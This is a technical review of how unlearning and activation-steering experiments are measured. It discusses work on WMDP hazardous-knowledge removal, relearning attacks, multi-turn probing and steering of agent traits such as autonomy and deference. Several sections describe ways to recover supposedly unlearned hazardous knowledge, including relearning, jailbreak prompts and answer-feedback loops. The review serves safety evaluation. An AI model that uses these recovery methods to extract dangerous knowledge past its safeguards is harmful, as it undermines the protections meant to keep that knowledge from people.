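Language-model tests often create a sharp drop in the curve by requiring several words to be correct at once. If each word of a memorized text independently has the same probability p of being correct, all n words are correct with probability pⁿ. In the following invented example, the log-odds of each word being correct, ln[p/(1 − p)], fall linearly from 8 to −4.

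| t | Log-odds per word | Log-probability per word | p | Three-word answer correct | Twenty-word passage correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | −0.004 | 0.996 | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | −0.04 | 0.961 | 88.7% | 45.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.37 | 0.690 | 32.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.8 | −1.6 | −1.78 | 0.168 | 0.5% | <0.1% |
| 1 | −4.0 | −4.02 | 0.018 | <0.1% | <0.1% |

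The chance of a correct passage falls to 50% at about t = 0.39, and the chance of a correct short answer at about t = 0.55. A test that counted a word as known whenever p exceeded 0.5 would show no change until t = 0.67 and then a drop from 100% to zero, although all three curves come from the same steady decline.

Researchers had a similar argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under one of two measures. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model assigned the correct option the highest probability. When they rescored the same arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger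 test sets also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, performed above chance.

Later work found sudden changes that this argument does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability of the correct option and still found a tipping point in two sets of exam questions. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add numbers fell into two distinct groups even under a continuous error score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly together during training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the question as unsettled. A sudden change in accuracy may therefore reflect a real change inside the model, but the accuracy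 curve alone can't establish that it does.

The remedy is to plot a continuous measure beside accuracy, such as the log-probability of the correct text or the classifier's evidence before it applies a cutoff. Log-probability can also hide changes, because it can't rise above zero. In the table it hardly moves before t = 0.4, while the log-odds fall throughout. An experimenter should therefore plot log-odds too, to check whether a flat stretch is really flat. If the log-odds also show a cliff, testing more blends near it would locate the change more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the edit had removed the information.

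### Whether suppression comes before unlearning

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri applied blending to language models. They tested 16 evenly spaced values of t, about 0.07 apart. The blends behaved much like the original model over a large part of the line, and strong forgetting appeared only after the weights moved past a threshold.

On a benchmark of news articles and books, a model's ability to reproduce passages word for word declined at a lower t than its ability to answer questions about them. From this order, Cheng and Amiri also infer a pattern they call "Suppress First, Unlearn Later", in which a model first stops reproducing the text and later loses the underlying knowledge.

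The table suggests another explanation, because the twenty-word passage disappears before the three-word answer even though every word becomes less probable at the same rate. Cheng and Amiri's benchmark scores both tasks more leniently than the table, using ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit based on the longest series of words that the output and the correct text share in the same order. Partial credit reduces the difference but may not remove it, since a model that gets one word wrong often continues with different text. If everything after the first error were wrong, the model at t = 0.6 would reproduce on average 11% of the passage and 50% of the short answer.

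On a second benchmark, TOFU, which consists of questions about invented authors, the later measure is "forget quality", the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the edited model's distribution of scores with that of a retrained model. Cheng and Amiri count any p-value above 0.05 as good. With 400 scores from each model, a distance of 0.20 between the distributions gives a p-value of about 0.0000002, 0.15 gives 0.0002, 0.10 gives 0.04, and 0.05 gives 0.70. If the distance shrank steadily with t, forget quality would stay near zero for most of the line and then jump, while word overlap could fall smoothly from the start.

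To test this interpretation, an experimenter could choose passages and answers of equal length that the original model predicts equally well, and compare their log-odds at each t. If the log-odds of the passages still fell first, the model would really be losing the two kinds of text at different doses. The later decline in the answers could still be suppression rather than removal, because an edit can suppress answers as well as passages.

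The two memorization scores can also miss large changes. Cheng and Amiri trained a curved path between two models they had edited with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representation of the forget set. Both scores stayed almost constant along the path, but a measure of how much the model leaks about which texts it was trained on ranged from −100 to +100.

### Connecting an edited model to a retrained one

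Cheng and Amiri also blended edited models with a retrained reference model instead of the original. Most unlearning methods did not connect smoothly to the reference on measures of forgetting, even when both models were about equally useful for other tasks. The exception was negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of DPO that uses only answers to avoid. Following earlier research, Cheng and Amiri interpret a smooth straight-line connection as a sign that two models use similar internal mechanisms, so they conclude that most methods reach their results differently from retraining.

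Unlike the curve from the original model, this comparison includes a standard for removal. But a barrier between two models does not prove that their mechanisms differ. For example, two networks can give identical outputs when one uses its first hidden unit to recognize Paris and its second to recognize Rome, and the other uses the same units in the opposite order. In a blend halfway between them, each unit responds to both cities. The problem is smaller when the two models share most of their training, as they do with TOFU's usual reference, which is the same pretrained model trained on the retain set alone.

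A smooth line can also be misleading, because it can connect models that fail for different reasons. Cheng and Amiri found that gradient ascent connected smoothly to every other unlearning method on the forget-set measures, and they take this as evidence of similar mechanisms. But the version of gradient ascent they used has no term to protect the retain set, so it can damage the model generally. A collapsed model and a narrowly edited one may both score near zero on the forgotten material, and the line between them will be smooth as long as no blend of their weights recovers that material.

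NPO's smooth connection to the reference would be better evidence of removal if its forgetting also persisted after relearning. Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned an NPO-edited model on ordinary Wikipedia text, and its forgetting quickly deteriorated on a different benchmark, which tests hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They did not report whether that model connected smoothly to a retrained one, so the two results do not contradict each other, but together they make it risky to infer removal from a smooth connection.

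### When no blend matches the reference

In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2026) tried to make an image classifier forget a random tenth of its training pictures. They blended the original network with each of three edited versions, looking for a blend that resembled a retrained network more closely than the edited version did. In all three cases, the best model was the edited version itself, at t = 1. They attribute this to loss barriers.

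Their figures suggest a simpler cause. The retrained network misclassified 10.5% of the forget set because it had never seen those pictures. The edited networks misclassified only 0.4% after further training on the retain set, 4.1% after training with random labels and 0.1% after gradient ascent, so all three had forgotten too little. If errors on the forget set rise steadily along the line, the closest match to the retrained network will be at t = 1 even without a barrier, and a better match might lie beyond it. An edit that had forgotten too much would be a clearer test, because the error rate along its line should reach the retrained network's before t = 1.

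Shi and Wang did find better models along a curve:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)θ_c + t²θ₁

The extra set of weights θ_c was trained to raise error on the forget set and keep it low on the retain set. For the network edited with random labels, the average gap from the reference fell from 2.70 percentage points to 1.46. The curve is therefore useful for unlearning, but it is unsuitable as a dose axis. Because θ_c introduces new unlearning in the middle, a point on the curve does not represent a weaker dose of the original edit.

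Barriers may be more informative about how easily an edit can be reversed. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers forget unusual pictures, such as atypical aeroplanes. Further training on the retain set alone raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures from about 50% to nearly 100% for many methods, while a retrained network stayed at 50%. Edited networks resisted this recovery better if they were far from the original or separated from it by a barrier. A barrier concerns general performance along the line between the two networks, so it does not depend on the shape of the target's curve.

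Distance alone is a poor guide, however. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that an edit can move the weights far by changing weights that the retained abilities need, which makes the model look robust when it is only damaged. A small edit concentrated on the weights most important to the forget set may resist relearning better. A barrier could also come from general damage, so an experimenter who finds one should check the edited model's other abilities and then test directly whether further training restores the forgotten material.

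## Unlearning a language model harder, then training it again

Relearning, unlike blending, starts from the edited weights alone. An experimenter can unlearn a model at several strengths, or doses, briefly retrain each result, and plot accuracy against dose both after the edit and after relearning. Easy recovery suggests suppression, but low recovery may mean either removal or damage that brief training cannot repair.

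### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Let π(x) be the probability that a model gives to a text x from the forget set, and π₀(x) the probability it gave before unlearning. Gradient ascent minimizes

L = average of log π(x)

This loss has no lower limit. NPO minimizes

L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log[π(x)/π₀(x)])

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant, commonly 0.1. Differentiating both losses shows that NPO pushes log π(x) down just as gradient ascent does, but multiplies the push by 2σ(β log[π(x)/π₀(x)]). This factor starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.24 once log π(x) has dropped by 20, and to 0.01 once it has dropped by 50. NPO therefore slows down as it succeeds, which tends to flatten its dose-response curve, much as a fixed target does for ESD. The same learning rate is also a weaker dose under NPO than under gradient ascent.

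Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text are close to a random vector. A second loss term keeps its activations on other text near their original values.

### One removal request at four learning rates

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) varied two doses, the learning rate and the number of removal requests, and then trained the models again. They worked mainly with Yi-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters, which they had forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They also had Qwen-2.5-7B forget mathematical problems. Learning rates ranged from 3×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁵, and in the longer experiments they made between 6 and 100 requests in sequence.

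In the simplest sweep, Yi-6B received a single unlearning request at each of four learning rates. With plain gradient ascent, which has no retain term, accuracy fell as follows.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Share of forget accuracy lost | Share of retain accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
| 3×10⁻⁶ | 65.4% | 54.0% | 17% | 18% |
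| 4×10⁻⁶ | 62.4% | 52.3% | 21% | 20% |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 60.3% | 50.9% | 24% | 22% |
| 6×10⁻⁶ | 58.2% | 49.5% | 26% | 24% |

Across the four learning rates, forget accuracy falls in an almost straight line. If the plot also includes the original model at a dose of zero, the curve flattens, because accuracy falls 13.5 points over the first half of the range and only 7.2 over the second. Lu and colleagues associated straight lines with destruction and flattening ones with avoidance, so under their reading, this edit's classification would depend on the lowest dose plotted.

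Relearning on the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. For example, models unlearned with random labels, or with gradient ascent and a retain term, returned to about 77%. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single unlearning request only suppresses the material and does little harm elsewhere, with retain accuracy falling by 2–5%. Plain gradient ascent does not fit that description, because it reduced accuracy by nearly the same proportion on the forget and retain sets. Most of its curve therefore seems to reflect general damage, and relearning may have repaired that damage instead of uncovering specific hidden knowledge.

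### A hundred requests

Xu and colleagues call forgetting *catastrophic* if accuracy drops sharply on both the forget set and the retain set, and *non-catastrophic* if retain accuracy hardly changes. They call it *reversible* if relearning brings forget accuracy nearly back to its original level, and *irreversible* if a large loss persists. Together these distinctions give four regimes, of which a developer who wants removal is looking for the irreversible, non-catastrophic one. The definitions set no numerical limits, and the researchers acknowledge that precise thresholds would depend on the method and the task.

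Repeated requests to Yi-6B under gradient ascent produced catastrophic forgetting of both kinds.

| Learning rate | Requests | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 6×10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

After 100 requests, forget accuracy was zero at both 6×10⁻⁶ and 3×10⁻⁵. With relearning, the first model recovered completely and the second hardly at all. The dose-response curve for forget accuracy could not show this difference because it had already reached its floor. The second model's retain accuracy was also 0.0% after unlearning and only 1.8% after relearning, so its failure to recover is not evidence that the edit removed the forget set in particular.

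The two doses are not interchangeable either. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of requests gives 3.0×10⁻⁴ for the first row and 1.8×10⁻⁴ for the fourth. Accuracy fell more with the larger product, but the loss was harder to reverse with the smaller one.

The point at which recovery failed also varied between experiments. At a rate of 5×10⁻⁶ and 100 requests, Yi-6B recovered fully, but Qwen-2.5-7B still scored zero on grade-school mathematics after relearning, down from 80.1% originally. With only six requests at that rate, Qwen recovered to 77.8%. Six unlearning requests under NPO at the same rate raised Qwen's accuracy on a harder mathematics test from 9.0% to 24.1%, although the edit was meant to make it forget mathematical problems.

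### What relearning adds and what it damages

Several relearned models scored higher on the forget set than the original model, reaching up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning usefully reorganizes the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that relearning gave the models extra training on the test texts. Giving the original model the same extra training would show how much of the score comes from that training. The comparison also needs a retrained reference, which the researchers considered too expensive.

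Relearning on other data avoids this problem. After 100 requests at 6×10⁻⁶, training on an equal amount of retain-set text raised forget accuracy from zero to 75.9%, and training on unrelated text raised it to 65.7%. Neither could have taught the model the forgotten texts directly. However, a competent model can predict part of a scientific abstract it has never seen, so some of this recovery probably reflects the return of general language ability.

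Relearning could also harm a model. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵ and six requests, gradient ascent with a retain term left forget accuracy at 77.0% and the grade-school mathematics score at 37.8%, both close to the original. Relearning then lowered them to 61.6% and 7.3%. It may have used the same high learning rate as the edit, which would explain the damage. The poor recovery after 100 requests at this rate may therefore come partly from the recovery procedure. Applying the same relearning to the unedited model would show whether the procedure itself does harm.

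Xu and colleagues also tried four weaker recovery probes: rewording the questions, adding a jailbreak prompt, supplying five examples from the forget set, and rounding the weights to four bits. In the model unlearned at 6×10⁻⁶, none of these raised forget accuracy above 0.03%, but relearning restored it to 78.2%. Someone who tried only the weaker probes might have concluded that the material was gone.

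### Measuring the change inside the model

Xu and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations, hoping to predict recovery without relearning. One of their measures uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They located the average activation of each layer on a plane defined by the original model's first two components, and measured how far unlearning moved it. This movement is the *PCA shift*. Its average size over L layers is

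D = (1/L) Σ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ⁰‖

where pᵢ⁰ and pᵢ are the positions for layer i before and after the edit.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities between inputs. If K and K′ are tables of how similar each pair of inputs looks to the original and edited models, after centring, then

CKA = Tr(KK′) / √(Tr(K²)Tr(K′²))

A value of 1 means the two models relate the inputs to one another in the same way, and a value near 0 means the patterns have nothing in common. The third measure, *Fisher information*, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct output with respect to each weight. It is high for weights where a small change strongly affects the model's predictions.

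After gradient ascent on Yi-6B with 100 requests, the PCA distance on the forget set was 9.6 at the lowest learning rate, 11.5 at 5×10⁻⁶ and 133 at 3×10⁻⁵. Relearning reduced the first two distances to about 2 and 1, but the third only to 105. CKA stayed high in the two reversible cases and fell towards zero in the irreversible one, where most weights also lost much of their influence on the output. The distance therefore distinguished between models that all had low forget accuracy.

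Distance does not work as a general scale, though. Yi-6B recovered fully at a distance of 31.7, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered almost nothing at 33.9. Even within the Llama model, a larger distance could come with more recovery. After a gradient ascent edit with a distance of 2.6, the model recovered from 0.0% to 77.2%, but after a strong NPO edit with a distance of only 1.3, it recovered from 20.6% to 43.6%.

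A large distance also does not distinguish removal from collapse. In the Yi-6B model that failed to recover, the distance was 121 on the retain set, nearly as large as on the forget set. An edit that removed only the target should move the target's representations much more than those of other material.

### A loss that seemed permanent

Xu and colleagues found one candidate for irreversible but non-catastrophic forgetting. They combined gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, a method that changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set.

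After 50 unlearning requests at 2×10⁻⁵, Yi-6B's forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning on retain data raised it only to 46.9%. At 4×10⁻⁵, forget accuracy fell to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%. The representations of the forget set had moved two to three times as far as those of the retain set, unlike in the collapsed model. Edits to two other models gave similar results.

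The researchers call this case only "seemingly" irreversible. Their caution is justified because they never relearned these models on the forget set, and in their main experiments as little as a tenth of that set restored performance. The first WAGLE test also used half as much retain data as a full relearning run, and a test this weak can make a reversible edit look irreversible. After ordinary gradient ascent at 6×10⁻⁶, which full relearning reversed, 30% of the usual retain data brought forget accuracy back to just 11.2%, and 60% brought it back to 45.2%.

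The edit also lowered retain accuracy, by 9.6 points in the first test and 14.1 in the second, so the label "non-catastrophic" understates the damage. Still, it affected the forget set much more than the retain set, which makes it a more plausible case of removal than the collapsed models.

### Low recovery for the wrong reason

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured both how much unlearned knowledge a model recovered and how much unlearning damaged its handling of unrelated text. They unlearned hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. For each edited model, they calculated how much the Fisher information had changed on forget-set text and on ordinary Wikipedia text. They then gave every model the same brief relearning.

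| Method | Change on forget-set text | Change on Wikipedia text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods that hardly changed the model | under 0.1% | under 1% | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| RMU | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.274 |
| Gradient ascent and two other destructive methods | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.000 to 0.012 |

RMU regained the most accuracy, so it would rank last on that measure, but the other models' small gains do not show that unlearning succeeded. Three of them had lost almost no accuracy, so they had little to regain. The destructive methods had reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to chance, but had also severely damaged general performance. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore use the change on ordinary text to check whether a model that appears to resist relearning has instead collapsed.

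Reporting recovery as a share of the accuracy lost would account for the models that never forgot. For the others, the experimenter needs to know whether the retained abilities recover when the target does not. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, RMU at the highest learning rate reduced forget accuracy to 2.3% and retain accuracy to 5.1%. Relearning brought retain accuracy back to 87% of its original level but forget accuracy to only 58%, even though the relearning data came from the forget set. This difference suggests a loss specific to the target, at least under that amount of relearning, whereas a failure to recover either ability would not.

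### Models that stop changing their answers

Conversation can also be used to probe for recovery. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked unlearned models questions from WMDP's biology section and then let them answer again. In one version they told the model when its answer was wrong. In another they also prevented it from repeating that answer, and in a third they only asked it to reconsider.

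After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct at first answered 25.0% of the questions correctly, the chance rate for four options. When it had to replace its wrong answers, it chose correctly 67.5% of the time, about twice the 33% expected from guessing among the remaining three. The edit had clearly left much of the knowledge in place. The model could evidently still understand multiple-choice questions and select correct answers, even though it scored only 24.8% on a broad test of general knowledge. A single-question control would therefore have wrongly suggested total collapse.

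Pan and Wang then raised the learning rate of the unlearning step, and second-round accuracy fell. But the models also stopped changing their answers, whether Pan and Wang told them that they were wrong or merely asked them to reconsider. If R₁ is first-round accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the model changes, and a the share of those changes that are correct, then accuracy after feedback is

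R₂ = R₁ + (1 − R₁)ca

For the Llama model above, c was 58% and R₂ was 59.2%, which implies that a was about 79%. If the edit reduced c to 5% without changing a, which measures the model's knowledge, R₂ would drop to about 28% and recovery would almost vanish. Pan and Wang therefore attribute the greater apparent robustness to rigid behaviour rather than removal.

Rigidity cannot explain all of the results. Accuracy also fell in the version that forced the model to change its wrong answer. That decline could reflect lost knowledge or general damage, and general knowledge scores also fell at high learning rates. Plotting a for both the hazardous questions and harmless ones would help to separate these explanations.

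RMU gave a different pattern. The Llama model kept nearly all of its general knowledge, scoring 55.2% compared with 57.4% originally, and its forced second answers on hazardous biology were correct only 36.8% of the time, close to chance. These scores look like selective removal, but the forgotten topic still had a strong and distinctive effect on the model. After a conversation that included hazardous biology questions, its general knowledge score fell to 23.0%. Similarly, in the experiment that Ren and colleagues reviewed, an unlearned question disrupted the answer to an ordinary one beside it.

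### Stages within a single run

The number of training steps can serve as the dose instead of the learning rate. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) trained models to unlearn two contested political narratives, one about the causes of Russia's war against Ukraine and one about American support for Taiwan. They saved each model every 10 steps, up to step 260, and used an evaluation called LENS to test whether the model still presented the narrative as credible.

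Early in a run, the models had often barely changed. By the middle, they repeated the narrative less often and still gave usable answers. Later in the run, further reductions could come mainly from repetitive, broken or empty text. A plot of the narrative's frequency alone would show continuous progress through the middle and late stages.

To choose a version, Makovska and Fletcher penalize broken answers. If B answers repeated the narrative before unlearning, A usable answers repeat it afterwards, and D of N new answers are broken, the score is

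SCE = s(1 − g)², with s = (B − A)/B and g = D/N

and s counts as zero if the narrative became more common. Suppose the number of answers repeating the narrative falls from 40 to 10 out of 50, and 5 answers are broken. Then s is 0.75, g is 0.1 and the score is 0.61. If every answer is broken, the score is zero even though the narrative has vanished.

The score measures damage only in answers to prompts about the narrative. One version of TAIDE-Gemma, a model adapted for Taiwan, received a perfect score of 1.000 in English, but the average probability it gave to each correct token in unrelated reference answers had fallen by a factor of about 118. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had fallen by only 1.3 points. An experimenter who chooses the wrong measure for the second curve can therefore miss the collapse that the curve is meant to detect.

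Makovska and Fletcher did not retrain their models after unlearning, so the middle stage may be pure suppression. They describe it as a shift in the explanations a model gives, not as erasure of the narrative. Their title also mentions suppression and collapse, but not removal.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models at equal forget accuracy, because the doses of different methods have no common unit. It also measures recovery on facts left out of the relearning data, so models cannot improve simply by practising the test answers.

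Their experiments concern a proposed reason why relearning works so well. Most unlearning methods change a model's activations mainly along the few directions in which they vary most, called dominant components, and relearning readily reverses those changes. In a simplified model, the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses after T steps is roughly

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant component, it has reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed an addition to existing methods that directs unlearning towards the minor components.

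This formula also gives a reason not to equate resistance with removal, because a change along a minor component may be reversible, but only slowly, like the effect of an antagonist that takes hours to wash out. Xiao and colleagues also argue that some of these changes would persist even under long relearning, since the relearning examples push in inconsistent directions along minor components. Their comparisons measure resistance and do not include a retrained reference.

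In Xiao and colleagues' main comparison on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, relearning raised accuracy by 17.0 points with the existing method and by only 5.7 with the addition. But the models started at different accuracies, 20.2% and 25.9%, so the gains were not comparable. The researchers therefore saved the model after every pass through the training data, relearned every saved version, and compared versions with nearly equal forget accuracy.

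| Questions | Method | Unlearning steps | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Existing method | 96 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With the addition | 208 | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Existing method | 154 | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With the addition | 231 | 22.8% | 25.4% |

The addition still helped, but its advantage in the cybersecurity gain shrank from 11.3 points to 6.6. The prediction error on ordinary text was also nearly equal in each pair, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps would have been misleading, because the modified method needed more than twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy on the cybersecurity questions.

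Two models with equal accuracy may not have forgotten equally if both scores are at the floor. All four models in the table scored near 25%, which is chance. Similarly, two of the Yi-6B models had zero accuracy but opposite recoveries. An experimenter who saves every version and runs relearning on each can avoid the floor by matching the methods earlier, for instance where forget accuracy is still 40%. Plotting accuracy after relearning against accuracy before it would extend the comparison to the whole run without requiring a common dose scale.

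## Turning up a steering vector

When a model recovers forgotten material after relearning, it can be hard to tell whether it had kept the material or learned it again. Steering avoids this uncertainty because it leaves the knowledge in the weights untouched. It therefore serves as a control for the method, since any curve shape it produces can occur without removing knowledge.

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts. To steer a model towards joy, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 joyful texts written by another language model and 500 texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. If the average activation were (3, 1) for the joyful texts and (1, 1) for the others, the steering vector v would be (2, 0). Adding v with a coefficient of 1.5 would move an activation from (1, 2) to (4, 2), and a negative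 coefficient would move it in the opposite direction.

### Adding a direction and deleting one

Suppose the activation along a unit vector u is 3 when a prompt mentions the target and 1 when it doesn't, and a later layer responds to anything above 2. Steering by −4 along u changes these values to −1 and −3. The later layer now responds to neither prompt, but the gap between them is still 2, so a lower threshold would separate them as well as before.

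An operator can instead *project out* the direction, which means replacing h with

h − (u·h)u

where u·h is the size of the activation along u. Both prompts then give 0, and later layers cannot use u to tell them apart. Projection can therefore delete information for the rest of that run, although other directions may carry a copy and the weights still hold whatever produced it. A partial projection, h − β(u·h)u, shrinks the gap by the share β. It lowers the gain, whereas steering shifts the threshold, and the invented unit showed that these two edits can produce the same curve at a single cue.

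Adding αv to an activation h loses no information at that layer, because subtracting αv recovers h. Later layers may still lose information, since most language models rescale their activations to a standard size. For example, the activations (0, 1) and (0, −1) are 2 apart, but if we add 100 to the first coordinate of each and rescale both to length 1, they are 0.02 apart. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a standard language-model architecture that, as α grows, the next-word probabilities approach a limit that depends on v and not on the prompt. At that limit, sensitivity to the prompt measured from the output alone would be zero, even though the weights had lost nothing.

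### Why most words rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived their rise-and-fall result from a much simpler model. Each context has its own activation, and a single linear map turns that activation into a score for every word. They assume that each word belongs to only one concept, that each context contains words from only one concept, and that a word is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

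Let p(z) be the probability of the word z after some prompt, before steering. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average after the comparison contexts. Since v is the difference between the average activations of the same two groups, and the map from activations to scores is linear, the steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

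where the sum runs over all words z′. The rate at which a word's log-probability changes is then

d ln p_α(z)/dα = M(z) − M̄(α)

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all words, weighted by their current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to words with a high M, so this average rises. A word becomes more likely until the average overtakes its own M, and less likely after that. Only the words with the highest M keep rising throughout.

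Suppose an experimenter steers towards weather, and the only possible next words are "the", "rain" and "monsoon", with M values of 0, 2 and 3.

| α | "the" | "rain" | "monsoon" | Both weather words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 37.7% | 11.4% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 49.9% | 41.0% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 30.7% | 68.5% | 99.2% |
| 5 | <0.1% | 5.7% | 94.3% | >99.9% |

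The probability of "rain" peaks at about 52% when α is 1.7. By α = 5 it is lower than it was without steering, even though the vector promotes weather and steering removes nothing from the model. An experimenter who tracked only that word would miss the steady rise of the weather concept as a whole.

The formula also gives the log-odds between any two words:

ln[p_α(z)/p_α(z′)] = ln[p(z)/p(z′)] + α[M(z) − M(z′)]

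In this simplified model, the log-odds change in a straight line, so steering is a pure threshold shift, like the suppression of the invented unit. The probability curve can still take several shapes. Suppose each unit of steering lowers the log-odds of a target word by 1 against its only alternative. If the word starts at 50%, it falls to 27%, 12% and 5% over the first three units, and the curve flattens. If a more direct prompt starts it at 98%, it falls to 95%, 87% and 71%, and the curve steepens. A short sweep around 50% would look almost straight. Steering can therefore produce both of the shapes that Lu and colleagues used to tell destruction from avoidance, depending only on the prompt and the range of doses.

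Steering also damages the model's general performance. In the simplified model, the average prediction error near α = 0 rises with the square of α, so doubling a small dose quadruples the damage. On a million tokens of web text, the real models' error followed the same U shape around zero and levelled off at large doses as the outputs stopped depending on the prompt.

Real text violates the assumptions about concepts, since contexts mix concepts and few abstract concepts correspond to a fixed list of words. In the real models, the probabilities of individual words still rose and fell, but the S-shaped curve for whole concepts was less regular. For some layers, concepts and doses, the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, and the output degenerated before the concept became dominant.

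### Three patterns from five vectors

The theory is about the next word, whereas Yap measured what an agent does over several turns. Yap made steering vectors for five traits of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses about three billion parameters per token. For each vector, Yap trained a linear probe to predict the trait from the model's internal features, then converted the probe's weights into a direction in the activations. The model worked through 50 scenarios at each setting, with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user for help.

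The table gives the best result for each trait. Effect sizes are differences from the unsteered model in standard deviations, and R² measures how well the probe predicted the trait.

| Trait | R² of the probe | Requests for help | Other tool calls | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.865 | −0.87 | +1.04 | Inverted U |
| Deference | 0.737 | −0.58 | +0.80 | Inverted U |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.792 | −0.60 | +0.39 | Phase transition |
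| Persistence | 0.561 | −0.45 | +0.28 | Pure suppression |
| Risk calibration | 0.795 | −0.51 | 0.00 | Pure suppression |

In the inverted U, the effect grew with the dose until the model suddenly stopped producing usable output. Steering with the deference vector only while the model read the prompt had an effect on other tool calls of 0.23 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.80 at 2. At 3, the model made no tool calls in 84% of scenarios.

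Steering for tool-use eagerness at a coefficient of 2 raised the share of scenarios with no tool calls from 38% to 58%. At 3, the average number of calls was 4.26, compared with 1.34 without steering, and 88% of them were web searches. Yap calls this a phase transition. The increase at 3 is large, but the drop in eagerness at 2 is a difference of 10 scenarios out of 50, or about two standard errors if the scenarios are independent. Yap tested 35 steered conditions, so one or two differences of that size could easily arise by chance, and without the drop the curve would show only a late jump.

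The third pattern, which Yap calls pure suppression, is a decline in requests for help with no other action replacing them. Yap's term describes the shape of the curve, but all three patterns come from suppression in this report's sense, because none of the five vectors removed anything from the weights. Requests for help fell for every trait, so that curve alone was not enough to tell which vectors had redirected the model and which had only made it do less.

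Neither the accuracy of the probe nor the size of the vector predicted the pattern. The vectors for tool-use eagerness and risk calibration came from the same layer and the same set of internal features, and their probes were almost equally accurate. Yet the vectors were nearly perpendicular, and only the tool-use vector made the model use its tools more. Evidently, a probe can find a direction that predicts a behaviour but doesn't influence it. The model still made tool calls in 74% of scenarios under a push 12.8 times the typical activation, while a smaller push along the deference direction, 10.2 times the typical activation, stopped all tool calls.

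A curve may also be flat simply because the experimenter applied the vector at the wrong time. Autonomy steering had no detectable effect at coefficients of 1 or 2 when Yap applied it only while the model was writing, but it had a strong effect at 2 when Yap also applied it while the model read the prompt.

### A model that corrects itself

Steering can also lose some of its effect while still switched on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards subjects unrelated to the question. When asked how to calculate a probability while the vector promoted body positions, the model began to write about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. It never restarted like this in the unsteered control trials.

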